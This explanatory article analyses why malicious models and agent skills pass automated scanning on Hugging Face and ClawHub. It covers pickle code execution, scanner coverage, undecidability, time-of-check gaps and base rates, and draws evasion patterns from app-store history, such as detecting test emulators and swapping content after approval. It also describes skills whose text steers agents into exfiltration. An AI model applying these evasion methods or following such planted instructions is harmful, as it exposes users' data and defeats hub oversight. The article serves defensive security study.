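# How malicious uploads pass automated malware scanning on public AI model and agent-skill hubs

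## What hubs host and how they scan it

People mostly share AI models and add-ons for AI agents through hubs, which are public websites where anyone can upload or download packages. Hugging Face, the largest hub for models, held 2.2 million public models in October 2025 (xcid and bquintero, 2025, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*). Cisco, the network company behind one of Hugging Face's malware scanners, has put the hub's growth at one new model every seven seconds. ClawHub is a newer hub for agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that give an AI agent a new ability. It serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their files and accounts. Both hubs receive too many uploads for people to review by hand, so they rely on automated scanners, and malicious uploads have passed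 the scanners on both.

### What a download contains and when it can act

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, called a repository. Most of the space is taken up by weights, the numbers that training produced. The repository also holds settings, documentation and, for models with an unusual design, Python files that tell the user's software how to build the model. A skill is much smaller. Its main file is a text file named SKILL.md, written in ordinary language for the agent to read, and it may also include scripts or other resources.

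Uploaded files can do harm only when a program or agent loads or reads them, which happens at different times for different parts of an upload.

A malicious model can run code as early as loading. If its weights are in pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, the file can call functions while the software is still reading it. Custom code in the repository can run next, though Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, normally asks for consent before it runs a repository's Python files. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 that, on one loading route, copied a repository's code to the user's disk before asking and left it there if the user declined. The code still could not run without consent at that point, but a later load that trusted the stored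 copy might have run it.

A chat template runs later and far more often. It is a small program, shipped with a language model, that turns a conversation into the single string of text the model takes as input, so the user's software runs it at every turn.

It is harder to determine when a skill will take effect, because the agent decides how to act on it. The agent reads the skill's instructions as guidance for a task, and may then run the bundled scripts or follow an instruction to fetch something from another site. OpenClaw warned in February 2026 that skills run with access to the user's tools and data, and that a malicious skill could send messages in the user's name or pass on private information. A skill can do this even if it contains no code.

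### How pickle rebuilds an object

A running Python program holds a model as nested objects, with tables of numbers inside layers and layers inside a network. To save the model, the program has to convert these objects into a sequence of bytes from which another program can rebuild them. Pickle does this by storing a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. In an example from Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a pickle that holds one sentence of text has only five instructions. The first three give the format version, the length of the block and the sentence itself, and the last two make Python store the sentence for reuse and stop.

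*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in loading a pickle-based model. First, the framework, such as PyTorch, finds the pickle instructions in the model file, which is often an archive such as a ZIP. Then a small interpreter within Python runs the instructions one by one. It keeps a stack of half-finished pieces, and each instruction either adds a piece to the top or does something with the pieces already there. At the stop instruction, the piece on top is the finished object. Finally, the framework assembles the model from such objects.

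Most pickle instructions only move data. But rebuilding a neural network takes more than numbers and text. It also requires loading the class that represents a layer and creating a layer with the specified settings. The format therefore has instructions for importing a function or class by name, calling what was imported, and altering an existing object. Qin and colleagues treat these as the security-sensitive operations.

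The import instruction accepts any name, so the interpreter will fetch and call either a class that holds a table of numbers or a function that starts another program. A pickle cannot carry the body of a new function, only the name of one already on the user's machine, but a standard Python installation includes functions general enough to do almost anything. The call happens during loading, before the user has used the model, and loading can then finish as usual. In Hugging Face's harmless demonstration, the added code ran and the original data still came back intact, so the person loading such a file may see nothing wrong.

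The names a file imports also don't establish whether it is malicious. Qin and colleagues point out that the same function can be used to rebuild a model legitimately in one file and to carry out an attack in another. The difference is in how the file uses the function, which is much harder to determine.

Safetensors and GGUF avoid the problem by storing data in a fixed layout, rather than instructions for building objects. A safetensors file holds numbers and a description of how they are arranged, and loading it runs no code from the file. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format in a project with EleutherAI and Stability AI, according to Hugging Face's announcement of its partnership with the security company Wiz. GGUF, common among people who run language models on their own computers, holds weights, settings and a chat template. Loading a GGUF file calls no function chosen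 by the uploader, but the chat template is a small program that the user's software runs later.

Pickle is less common than it was, but it is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). The publishers included NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. Refusing all pickle files would prevent users from loading some mainstream models, which is one reason hubs scan pickle instead of banning it.

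### Four kinds of check

The oldest method compares an upload with known malware. The scanner checks the file's bytes, or only its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the bytes that changes if any of them does), against a database of signatures. A match is strong evidence of malware, but a file without a match may be malware that nobody has reported yet.

A static scanner reads a file without running it and checks the contents against rules written in advance, so it can flag malware that has not been seen before. For a pickle, it might extract the names of all the imports, and for a script, it might search for risky code patterns. The rules can be a denylist, which forbids only listed items and so misses anything its authors failed to think of. They can also be an allowlist, which permits only listed items and so flags harmless ones that aren't on the list.

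A dynamic scanner loads or runs the upload in an isolated environment and judges its behaviour, such as which files it opens or which sites it contacts. It can judge only what the upload does during the scan. The isolation is essential. Qin and colleagues left one research tool, ModelTracer, out of their comparison because it loads the suspect pickle before analysing the record of what happened, which they considered unsafe on a user's own machine.

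Another method is LLM review, in which a language model reads the upload and judges whether it is malicious. Its appeal for skills is that it can assess prose as well as code. VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that pools the results of many antivirus engines, examined a skill and reported that nothing in the skill file was technically malware. The harm lay in what the text told the user to do next. A signature has nothing to match in such a file, but a human or a language model may notice that a productivity tool is asking for something it shouldn't need.

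Three figures describe how well a scanner performs. Scanning coverage is the share of files it manages to analyse, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless uploads it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious uploads it passes. These figures are best read together because researchers often compute the two error rates only over files the scanner managed to open, as Qin and colleagues do. Suppose a scanner receives 100 malicious files, fails to open 30 and catches 69 of the other 70. Its false-negative rate computed this way is 1.4%, but 31 malicious files were not flagged. What happens to the 30 unopened files depends on how the hub treats a file with no result.

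### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs every file in a repository through ClamAV each time someone saves a change (a "commit"), according to its *Malware Scanning* page. ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program from Cisco that began as a signature scanner for ordinary malware. Accounts differ on whether it also covers pickle. Hugging Face's page on pickle says it does not, but Cisco reports that an updated ClamAV detects loading risks in common model formats. Cisco also quotes Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, welcoming a single tool that protects against both kinds of threat. Cisco's account is very probably newer, since Hugging Face's pickle page still describes safetensors as an experiment.

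PickleScan, the second check, is a static scanner for pickle files. It reads a file's instructions without executing them, collects the names of everything the file would import, and compares them with lists of safe and unsafe imports. The hub shows the imports next to the file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face says that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis, does not audit the Python packages behind the names, and leaves the final judgement to the user.

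Qin and colleagues found that of 8,859 files from popular repositories with a valid pickle scan, 5,840 were marked "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". About a third of the files were marked "caution", which is too many for the label to be very informative, since someone would have noticed if anything close to a third of popular pickle files were malicious. The label mostly marks files with imports outside the known-safe list, and PickleScan often flagged harmless models in the same study.

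Three outside companies add results of their own:

- Protect AI has run its scanner, Guardian, over files in public repositories since October 2024, and the title of Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the scale a few months on. Guardian covers pickle, the Keras format and others, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page adds that it draws on reports from a community of bounty hunters.
- JFrog, which JFrog (2025) dates to March of that year, set out to cut false alarms. Code inside a model file is often innocent, so when JFrog's scanner finds some it parses the code and looks for malicious use, as Hugging Face explains, instead of flagging its mere presence.
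- VirusTotal joined in October 2025, and VirusTotal (2025) described the result as security context that users see before they download.

When someone visits a page, the hub sends each file's hash to VirusTotal and displays any existing verdict. It does not share file contents, for privacy reasons. A model that nobody has submitted to VirusTotal therefore has no verdict to show, which is presumably the case for most new uploads. This lookup, described in the announcement by xcid and bquintero, is narrower than the announcement's opening claim that VirusTotal now continuously scans every public repository.

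Hugging Face also searches uploads for passwords and access keys published by mistake, using a tool called TruffleHog, which it lists alongside ClamAV and PickleScan. This protects uploaders more than downloaders. In July 2026, the documentation menu on Hugging Face's site still listed Protect AI and JFrog.

A file can also have no label. According to Hugging Face, this means that the scan is running, is queued or has failed, and a scan can take a few minutes. A missing label is easy to mistake for a clean result. Among the files that might have contained pickle, Qin and colleagues found 1,266 without a valid result. They tested these themselves and found that 685 did need pickle to load, about 7% of all the pickle-based files in their sample. Some may have been waiting for a scan, but scans normally finish quickly, so failed scans probably account for most of them.

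Hugging Face mostly leaves files marked unsafe in place. It shows a warning on the repository and advises the owner to remove the file, and the warning disappears once the owner does. The company's test repository, *unsafe-model*, displays the notice "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe" above a list that still includes the file. When Harsh12 asked in 2023, in *About unsafe file on hugging face*, whether an uploader could lose their account over the label, the reply was that it only warns users and the owner. DeepLearning.AI's *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reported about a year later that the company mostly flags unsafe uploads without removing them, and that people download them at their own risk.

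Such a warning helps only people who see it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes it as a little tag next to the file for users browsing the hub, and says that people who download from such a source have "little to no protection". Many downloads are made by scripts that fetch a model by name without checking its tags. Organisations that want stronger protection have to enforce it themselves. Cisco, for example, sells network controls that can block potentially dangerous models from Hugging Face.

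### ClawHub

ClawHub added scanning by VirusTotal in February 2026, after reports of hundreds of malicious skills on the site, according to The Hacker News. OpenClaw says the site packs each new skill into a ZIP file in a fixed way, so that identical contents always give an identical hash, and looks up the hash at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no verdict from Code Insight, its language model, ClawHub uploads the whole package for a fresh scan. Code Insight starts from SKILL.md, follows it to any scripts or resources it mentions, and summarises what the package does from a security point of view, such as whether it downloads and runs outside code or contains instructions that might push an agent into unsafe behaviour.

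ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, kept suspicious ones available with a warning, and immediately blocked downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw also promised to rescan every active skill daily, in case a clean one had become malicious. This was stricter than Hugging Face's practice because VirusTotal received the whole package and ClawHub acted on bad verdicts. OpenClaw still warned that a carefully worded instruction to the agent could get past the scan.

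Alongside VirusTotal, OpenClaw was building its own reviewer, ClawScan. It began as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prompted to look for the risks to AI agents catalogued by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says VirusTotal and ClawScan were ClawHub's main screening tools from February to May 2026.

In June NVIDIA contributed a third tool, SkillSpector, which uses static rules and a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and mismatches between what a skill claims to do and what it does. ClawScan's role changed to assessing the other tools' findings. According to OpenClaw, a Codex agent now weighs the findings of static rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector together with the publisher's history and the skill's origin, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious before it appears in the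 catalogue. A SkillSpector finding is advisory and cannot block a skill by itself.

OpenClaw published the three scanners' results for 67,453 skills. The scanners hardly agreed at all, although OpenClaw had expected them to agree most of the time.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all 67,453 | Share of the 206 skills ClawScan called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 6.8% |
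| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static rules | 4,434 | 6.6% | not given |

All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, and 81.9% of the positive findings came from one scanner alone. OpenClaw attributes this to each tool looking for a different kind of risk, with VirusTotal covering known malware, static rules covering dangerous code, and SkillSpector covering what an agent might be led to do. That is plausible, and it would explain why SkillSpector flags half the site, since many legitimate skills need broad powers. But the overlap would also be low if the scanners were making many unrelated mistakes, and these figures don't show which explanation is right. ClawScan received VirusTotal's findings as input before it classified skills as malicious, so VirusTotal's high share in the last column partly reflects its influence on those classifications.

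The set of scanners has kept changing. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page listed SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's risk analysis as the parts of an audit. By September, OpenClaw had added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that checks agent instructions for known patterns of weakness and passes its findings to ClawScan. The late November version of the page no longer lists VirusTotal. OpenClaw does not seem to have announced a removal, and it may have stopped displaying the results without ending the scans. ClawScan's entry on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, suggests that VirusTotal was removed, because the profile meant to match ClawHub's production set-up consists of SkillSpector, static rules and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. However, that profile also omits A.I.G, so it cannot exactly match the November system.

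It is also unclear whether the daily re-scans still happen. OpenClaw announced them in February, but the November audit page does not mention them. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes a daily check, but it covers publishers' conduct and can lead to an automatic warning and later a ban. Anyone relying on re-scans to catch updates made after a skill has passed review would need to confirm that they still run.

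ClawHub users now see one of six statuses. "Pass" means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk. "Review" means that users should read the findings first, though the skill may well be legitimate. "Warn" means that there is a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means that users are advised not to install the skill. "Pending" means that the audits have not finished, and "Error" means that the audit could not be completed. Hugging Face shows a blank in both of these cases. The "Pending" status suggests that at least some listings are visible before their audit is done, which is slightly at odds with the promise that checks come before publication.

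A separate risk level, from low to high, describes how much power a skill has when used as intended. A skill that posts to a user's accounts can be rated medium even if it does only what it claims. A skill marked "Pass" may still have raised some suspicions, because ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary.

Besides the audits, signed-in users can report a skill, and moderators can hide it, quarantine it or block its installation while they investigate. ClawHub also rejects certain file types when one of its scanners cannot inspect them. This is a sensible way to handle gaps in scanner coverage, because uninspected files then count as failures instead of passes.

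### What each kind of check can read

ClawHub states on its audit pages that ClawScan does not execute the skill or test it at runtime. Hugging Face's descriptions of its scanners mention reading, parsing and lookups, but never loading a model in isolation to see what it does. As far as their documentation shows, neither hub runs the checks in the dynamic column of the table below. An entry in the table means that a check of that kind can take the part as input, not that it will judge it correctly.

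| Part of the upload | Known-malware signatures | Static rules | Dynamic scanning | LLM review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies of known files | Format and layout only | Only behaviour that the test inputs happen to bring out | No, the numbers mean nothing as text |
| Loading instructions (pickle) | Known files and byte patterns | Yes, chiefly the list of imports | Whatever happens during the test load | Only after another tool has turned them into text |
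| Custom code | Known files and byte patterns | Yes | The parts that run during the test | Yes |
| Chat template | Copies of known files | Yes, if the scanner extracts it from the model file | Only if the test formats a conversation | Yes, once extracted |
| Skill text | Copies of known files | Suspicious wording only | Only if an agent follows it during the test | Yes |
| Outside links | Addresses and files already reported | The address | Whatever the site serves on the day of the test | The address and the text around it |

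## What theory says about judging code before it is used

Even a scanner that could read every part of every upload would misjudge some of them. Fred Cohen argued in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. This limit still leaves room for defences, and it is probably not the main reason that scanners on hubs fail. Simpler problems, which can be described with basic probability, matter more in practice.

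### Cohen's argument

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs, meaning that it changes them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. His argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists, and call it D. Given any program, D always finishes and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. Someone can then write a program, P, that contains D and runs it on P itself.
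3. If D answers "virus", P does nothing more. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program.
4. So if D answers "virus", P infects nothing, and D is wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", P infects something, and D is wrong again.
6. D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector exists.

P is contrived, and nobody expects to find it on a hub. But a program like it can be built for any detector, including a version of D improved to handle P.

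The argument fails if D is itself a virus, since P would then be infectious simply because it runs D. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, credit Franz Steinparz with noticing this small flaw. Cohen's later proof, from 1989, uses the halting problem instead. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. David Evans explains the link simply in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. If we prevent any program from making lasting changes to files and add an infection step at the end, the combined program infects something only if the original one finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

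The same reasoning applies if the last step is something other than infection, such as sending someone's passwords to a stranger. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, known as Rice's theorem, in 1951. It covers properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Cohen's result is in effect a special case.

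"Steals passwords" is a property of this kind, whereas "contains the name of a certain function" concerns only the text, so a static scanner can check it perfectly. Static scanners check textual properties and use the results as evidence of what the code does. This evidence is often good but, as with the imports in a pickle file, not conclusive.

As Selçuk and colleagues explain, David Chess and Steve White later proved the stronger theoretical result that some self-altering viruses have no error-free detector. Even an analyst who fully understood one such virus could not write a program that detects that one virus without false positives.

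Malware is also hard to define, and perfectly predicting a program's behaviour would not solve that problem. Cohen pointed out that a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which may be malware or an ad blocker that the user wanted. Agent skills constantly raise the same difficulty. A skill that reads a user's email and sends messages might be helping the user or stealing from them, depending partly on what the user agreed to.

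### What the argument leaves open

Cohen showed that no virus detector can always give an answer and always be right, but a detector that gives up one of these requirements can still be useful. Evans notes that a detector that flags every program never misses a virus, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. It is more sensible to reject only the programs that the detector cannot prove harmless. If the proofs are sound, no malicious uploads pass, but some harmless ones are rejected because no method can prove every harmless program harmless.

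A detector can also be right nearly all the time. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) lists Rice's theorem and Cohen's result among the fundamental limits of security, but adds that such limits have never stopped progress in practice. Selçuk and colleagues note that several of the undecidable problems become decidable if the malware's time or memory is bounded. The bounded problems can still be NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

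Another approach is to limit what a file can express. Cohen observed that a system that can only display files cannot spread an infection, whatever the files contain. Safetensors follows the same principle, so its files contain no loading code for a scanner to check.

Restricted loaders apply the idea to pickle less drastically, by refusing any operation not on an allowlist. However, Qin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. Cohen had expected this kind of problem, arguing that cautious rules block some legitimate sharing each time they overestimate a danger, and so push a system towards isolation.

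A limited format protects only the step that it limits. Cohen also wrote that data and programs are not fundamentally distinct, because information has meaning only in its interpretation. A skill's text does nothing when displayed on a screen, but it works much like a program once an agent with access to files and accounts reads it. The limits would have to apply to the agent, because simplifying the text format would not help.

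### Why a test run cannot settle the matter

Cohen showed that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable, so running an upload and watching it does not avoid the need for prediction. The halting problem gives a sense of why, since however long a scanner watches, some program will wait longer before it acts.

A test run also happens in one environment, with a particular date, operating system and set of files, and follows only a few of the possible paths through the code. Malware often waits for a trigger. Selçuk and colleagues give dates, system events and commands received over the network as examples, and report that finding all such behaviour automatically is undecidable.

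Suppose that the harm appears with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all miss it is then

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 100, the chance of a miss is about 90%, so a hundred clean runs would be weak evidence of safety. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 runs.

Even these figures are too optimistic if the trigger is a date or something found only on a real user's machine. Runs in the same test environment are then not independent, because if the first misses the trigger, the rest will too. In that case p is zero for the scanner and may be close to one for the user. Varying the environment therefore helps more than repeating the run.

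Tools can also search the code for the conditions that lead to each path. MineSweeper, a research tool that Selçuk and colleagues describe, found the trigger in every real malware sample in its test, taking 2 to 28 minutes for each. But no automated test, including MineSweeper, is guaranteed to find every trigger. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* reports that years of fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) missed an unintentional one-line bug in the security tool Suricata, which a careful manual audit then found.

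### The gap between checking and use

A correct verdict can go out of date. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* quotes a 1974 description in which someone deliberately changes the relevant data between a validity check and the operation that depends on it.

In the classic cases, a program checks a file by name and then opens it by name, and between the two steps an attacker puts a different file under that name. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a method of searching for such flaws in Unix and reports a previously unknown one.

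A repository name on a hub has the same weakness, because it normally refers to whatever the uploader published most recently, while a scan result applies to one version. The attacker of a Unix program often had only milliseconds to make the switch, but an uploader can wait for weeks and choose the moment. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a Hugging Face campaign in which the uploader rewrote the chat templates of two models after publishing them.

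Repeated scanning narrows the gap. Hugging Face scans every new commit, and a daily re-scan like the one OpenClaw announced would leave a changed skill unexamined for at most a day. Neither covers a page on another site that a skill tells the agent to read. That page can change without changing the skill or its hash.

Repeating a check can fail to stop an attacker who controls the timing. Drew Dean and Alan Hu proposed in 2004 that a program check and open a file many times in a row, so an attacker would have to win every race. If the chance of winning one race is p, the chance of winning K of them is p^K, which soon becomes negligible as K grows. A year later, as Tsafrir and colleagues recount, Nikita Borisov and others found a way to slow the program down and win almost every race. This raised p close to 1, so p^K was close to 1 as well.

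A sounder remedy is to tie the check to the content. For Unix, David Mazières and Frans Kaashoek proposed checking a fixed reference to the file itself instead of its name. On a hub, the equivalent is to download the exact version that the scanner examined and confirm its hash. This protects everything inside the package, but not pages outside it.

AI agents can create another gap between checking and use after installation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes agents that check something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming it hasn't changed. An agent that reads a linked page and finds it harmless may get different text when it returns for instructions.

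### What a detection rate means when attackers can retry

Researchers usually measure detection on a fixed set of malicious samples, but an attacker whose upload fails can change it and try again. If a scanner catches each new variant independently with probability d, the attacker needs

1/(1 − d)

tries on average. At d = 95% that is 20 tries, and the odds of success pass one half at the fourteenth. Even at 99% the average is only 100, which is not many for someone who can automate the uploads.

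Treating upload attempts as independent is a rough assumption, and it can make an attacker's chance of eventually getting through look too high or too low. Variants of the same malware have much in common, so a scanner that detects a feature the attack needs will catch the hundredth variant as reliably as the first, and the attacker may never get through. But attackers also learn from rejections, so their later attempts tend to be better, and near copies of a variant that has passed will probably pass too. Some scanners, including ClamAV, are open source, so attackers can test variants privately and upload only those that pass. Banning a publisher after one malicious upload makes repeated public attempts harder but does not affect private testing.

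Cohen noted that although any particular virus can be detected, some virus can get around any given detection scheme. An attacker who knows the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm can stay below it, so Cohen suggested thresholds that adapt and are hard for outsiders to work out.

A scanner's measured detection rate is uncertain. A scanner that catches all 100 samples in a test could still miss up to about 3% of similar attacks, at the 95% confidence level. The test gives no estimate for kinds of attack it didn't include.

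### Why most alarms are false

Malicious uploads are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low the rate must be.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats Axelsson's example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, but about 10,000 healthy people test positive. Even if the test never misses a case, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

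The same calculation works for a hub. Düzgün found 5 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, among 226,310 that held GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the total of 226,310. The table applies two false-positive rates that Qin and colleagues measured for different scanners.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
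|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | About 1,584 | At most 5 | At most 0.3% |
| 25.1% | About 56,800 | At most 5 | At most 0.009% |

Those rates come from tests on pickle files, not GGUF, so the table is only an illustration. The true number of malicious repositories may also be higher than 5, but even if it were 50, false alarms at the lower rate would outnumber true ones by more than 30 to 1. For half of the alarms to be true with 5 malicious repositories, the scanner could flag only about 1 harmless repository in 45,000. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a scanner, because one that flagged nothing would be right 99.998% of the time.

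Reviewing 1,584 false alarms at ten minutes each would take 264 hours, which a large company could manage once. At the higher false-alarm rate, review would take about 9,500 hours. Many alarms may have the same harmless cause, and reviewers could then clear them in groups.

Results from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, show that the balance between malware found and false alarms can be much better. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector tuned to a 0.1% false-positive rate, which processed 91,949 packages in 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised 2 false alarms. The low false-positive rate helped, but malware was also more common, at about 1 package in 1,000. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), the lowest false-positive rate among older tools was 14.9% when a single alert was enough to flag a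 package. That rate would have produced about 370 false alarms a day at the same volume.

Organisations that scan only the packages they use can accept a higher false-positive rate. The newer detector, tuned to a 10% rate, also monitored 1,596 packages at a large software company. It produced an average of 1.24 false alarms a day, which the security team could check in a few minutes.

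## Earlier cases from app stores and software registries

Stores for phone apps and browser extensions had to screen uploads from strangers long before AI hubs did. Researchers and criminals have both got harmful software into these stores by hiding its harmful behavior during review. Their methods fall into four patterns, each of which exploits a different assumption behind the review.

| Pattern | What the software does | Assumption that fails |
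|---|---|---|
| Recognising the test environment | Looks for signs of a test and behaves well if it finds any | Software acts the same in a test as on a user's device |
| Delayed activation | Waits for a set time, a trigger or a change of environment | Any harm will appear during the test |
| Fetching harmful content later | Arrives without the harmful part and obtains it after review | The package contains everything that matters |
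| Post-approval change | Passes review in a harmless version, which the publisher later replaces | Users run the version that passed |

One piece of software can use several of these techniques at once. They also appear on AI hubs. For example, the uploader of two Hugging Face models rewrote their chat templates after publishing them.

### Google's Bouncer

Google let developers publish in its Android store (Android Market, later renamed Google Play) without waiting for approval, and relied on an automated scanner called Bouncer to find malware. It revealed the scanner in February 2012. Google's *Android and Security* (Lockheimer, 2012) explained that Bouncer checked each new app for known malware and compared it with apps it had already analysed. Bouncer also ran every app on a simulated Android phone to look for hidden malicious behaviour, which went further than any scanning the AI hubs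 describe doing themselves. It rescanned apps already in the store and examined new developer accounts to stop banned developers from returning.

That spring, the security researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller studied Bouncer by submitting an app that contacted their server whenever it ran (*Dissecting the Android Bouncer*, 2012). The server's log showed that Bouncer ran the app as soon as they saved the submission, before it was in the store, so they could study the scanner without exposing users to their experiments. Later apps sent back details of the simulated phone, and one let the researchers explore it during the test.

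Bouncer ran each app for five minutes on an emulator, software that imitates a phone's hardware. It tapped buttons and accepted dialogs as a user might, and let the app connect to the internet. The simulated phones all belonged to the same Google account and had the same single contact and a few photos. Oberheide told Dark Reading that he and Miller had found at least 20 ways to get past the scanner. The easiest was for an app to do nothing suspicious during the test.

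The scanner's virtual phones were easy to recognise because they were so alike. Reusing one virtual phone is convenient for the scanner's operator, but anything an app detects about it in one test will still be true in the next. Real phones differ in model, contents and use. An attacker therefore only has to find one feature that the test phones share and real phones lack, and doesn't need to understand how the scanner reaches its verdicts.

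Bouncer caught the researchers a couple of times when their early experiments were too blatant. After one alarm, Oberheide exchanged messages with what he took to be the usual test phone, then realised that a human reviewer was probably at the other end. Google suspended Miller's account. It also rejected his wife's credit card, because he had signed up for another account from the same internet address. Fooling an emulator doesn't hide who submitted an app, so Oberheide and Miller recommended that Google make more use of information about submitters.

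Some of the researchers' apps never ran, and the researchers guessed that a static check had stopped them. Trend Micro's *A Look at Google Bouncer* describes the scanner as purely dynamic, but this is probably wrong because Google's account also mentions a search for known malware.

Oberheide and Miller gave Google their findings before presenting them in June 2012. Trend Micro wrote the next month that Google had reportedly changed some characteristics of its Bouncer scanner. The researchers said Google could easily hide the most obvious identifiers and, with more effort, run the tests from a wider range of network addresses. They thought it would be hard to build a convincing imitation of a real person's phone, and Oberheide did not expect a quick solution. Their general advice was to avoid giving attackers feedback, since the scanner's open internet connection had let the researchers learn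 from every attempt.

Bouncer was probably still worth having. Google counted 40% fewer potentially malicious downloads from its store in the second half of 2011 than in the first, even though Android device activations grew 250% that year. Security companies reported more Android malware over the same period. iTnews' *Google employs Bouncer to cleanse Android malware* cites Juniper Networks' finding that malicious samples had risen 472% since July. Both figures can be right, because Juniper counted malicious samples and Google counted downloads from its own store.

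Google got the 40% figure by comparing two periods, so other changes in the store may explain part of the fall, and it could count only the malware it had recognised. The fall is also weak evidence that Bouncer deterred attackers from trying at all, because Bouncer was still a secret in 2011. Most of its effect probably came from removing apps and barring developers, although some attackers may have gone elsewhere after their apps kept disappearing. Oberheide and Miller expected Bouncer to catch crude malware and miss sophisticated malware. They did not think it made attacks much harder yet, but added that it "doesn't have to be perfect to be useful".

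### How many test environments give themselves away

Bouncer was not unusual. In *Rage Against the Virtual Machine* (2014), Petsas, Voyatzis and colleagues tested 12 tools that analysed Android apps by running them. Three were downloadable programs and nine were online services. The researchers first submitted an app that tried ten ways of recognising an emulator and reported which ones worked. They then took ten known malicious apps from different families, added one of the ten checks to each, and compared each tool's reports on the original and altered versions.

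Every tool failed at least five of the ten checks. If a tool failed a check in the first stage, malware carrying that check hid its behaviour from the tool in the second stage. The checks looked for three broad classes of difference between an emulator and a phone.

| Class of difference | Why it gives the emulator away | Result | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed information, such as device identifiers | Emulators often keep default values that no real phone would have | 11 of the 12 tools failed at least one check, and 6 failed the simplest | Replace the defaults with realistic values |
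| Sensor readings, such as movement | The readings never change and arrive at regular intervals | All 12 failed every check | Simulate sensors realistically or replay recordings from real phones |
| Processor behaviour | Some code runs slightly differently on imitated hardware | Every tool able to run the code failed | Use hardware support for virtual machines, or run such code on real phones |

The first class is easy to fix, but the others are harder. Producing realistic sensor data requires knowing how people handle their phones. Petsas and colleagues also warn that imitating the processor more exactly would slow the emulator, and an app could then detect it by its speed.

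Three of the online services leaked information from their test environments even though they gave apps no internet connection. Their published reports included details that an app could control, and the researchers read their results from those details. This is another form of the feedback problem that Oberheide and Miller had described.

Only one of the 12 tools warned that an app seemed to be looking for an emulator, and it did not warn about the sensor checks. Such warnings are useful because checking for an emulator is itself evidence that an app is malicious. Another option is to run the same app in several environments and compare its behavior. Petsas and colleagues mention DISARM, a research system that works this way. An app that is active in one environment and quiet in another deserves a closer look, even if nobody knows what it reacted to.

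Petsas and colleagues called Bouncer vulnerable based on the 2012 work and did not test it themselves. They note that some real malware already used such checks, but they did not measure how much.

A second study from 2014 suggests why operators can't simply remove the differences one by one. In *Morpheus*, Jing, Zhao and colleagues built a program that automatically compared emulators with real devices and found more than 10,000 differences that an ordinary app could observe. They searched only 3 of the 33 kinds of source they had identified. They then tried 30 of the most promising differences on 9 analysis tools and 128 real phones and tablets. Three of the 30 were each enough to classify all 137 correctly.

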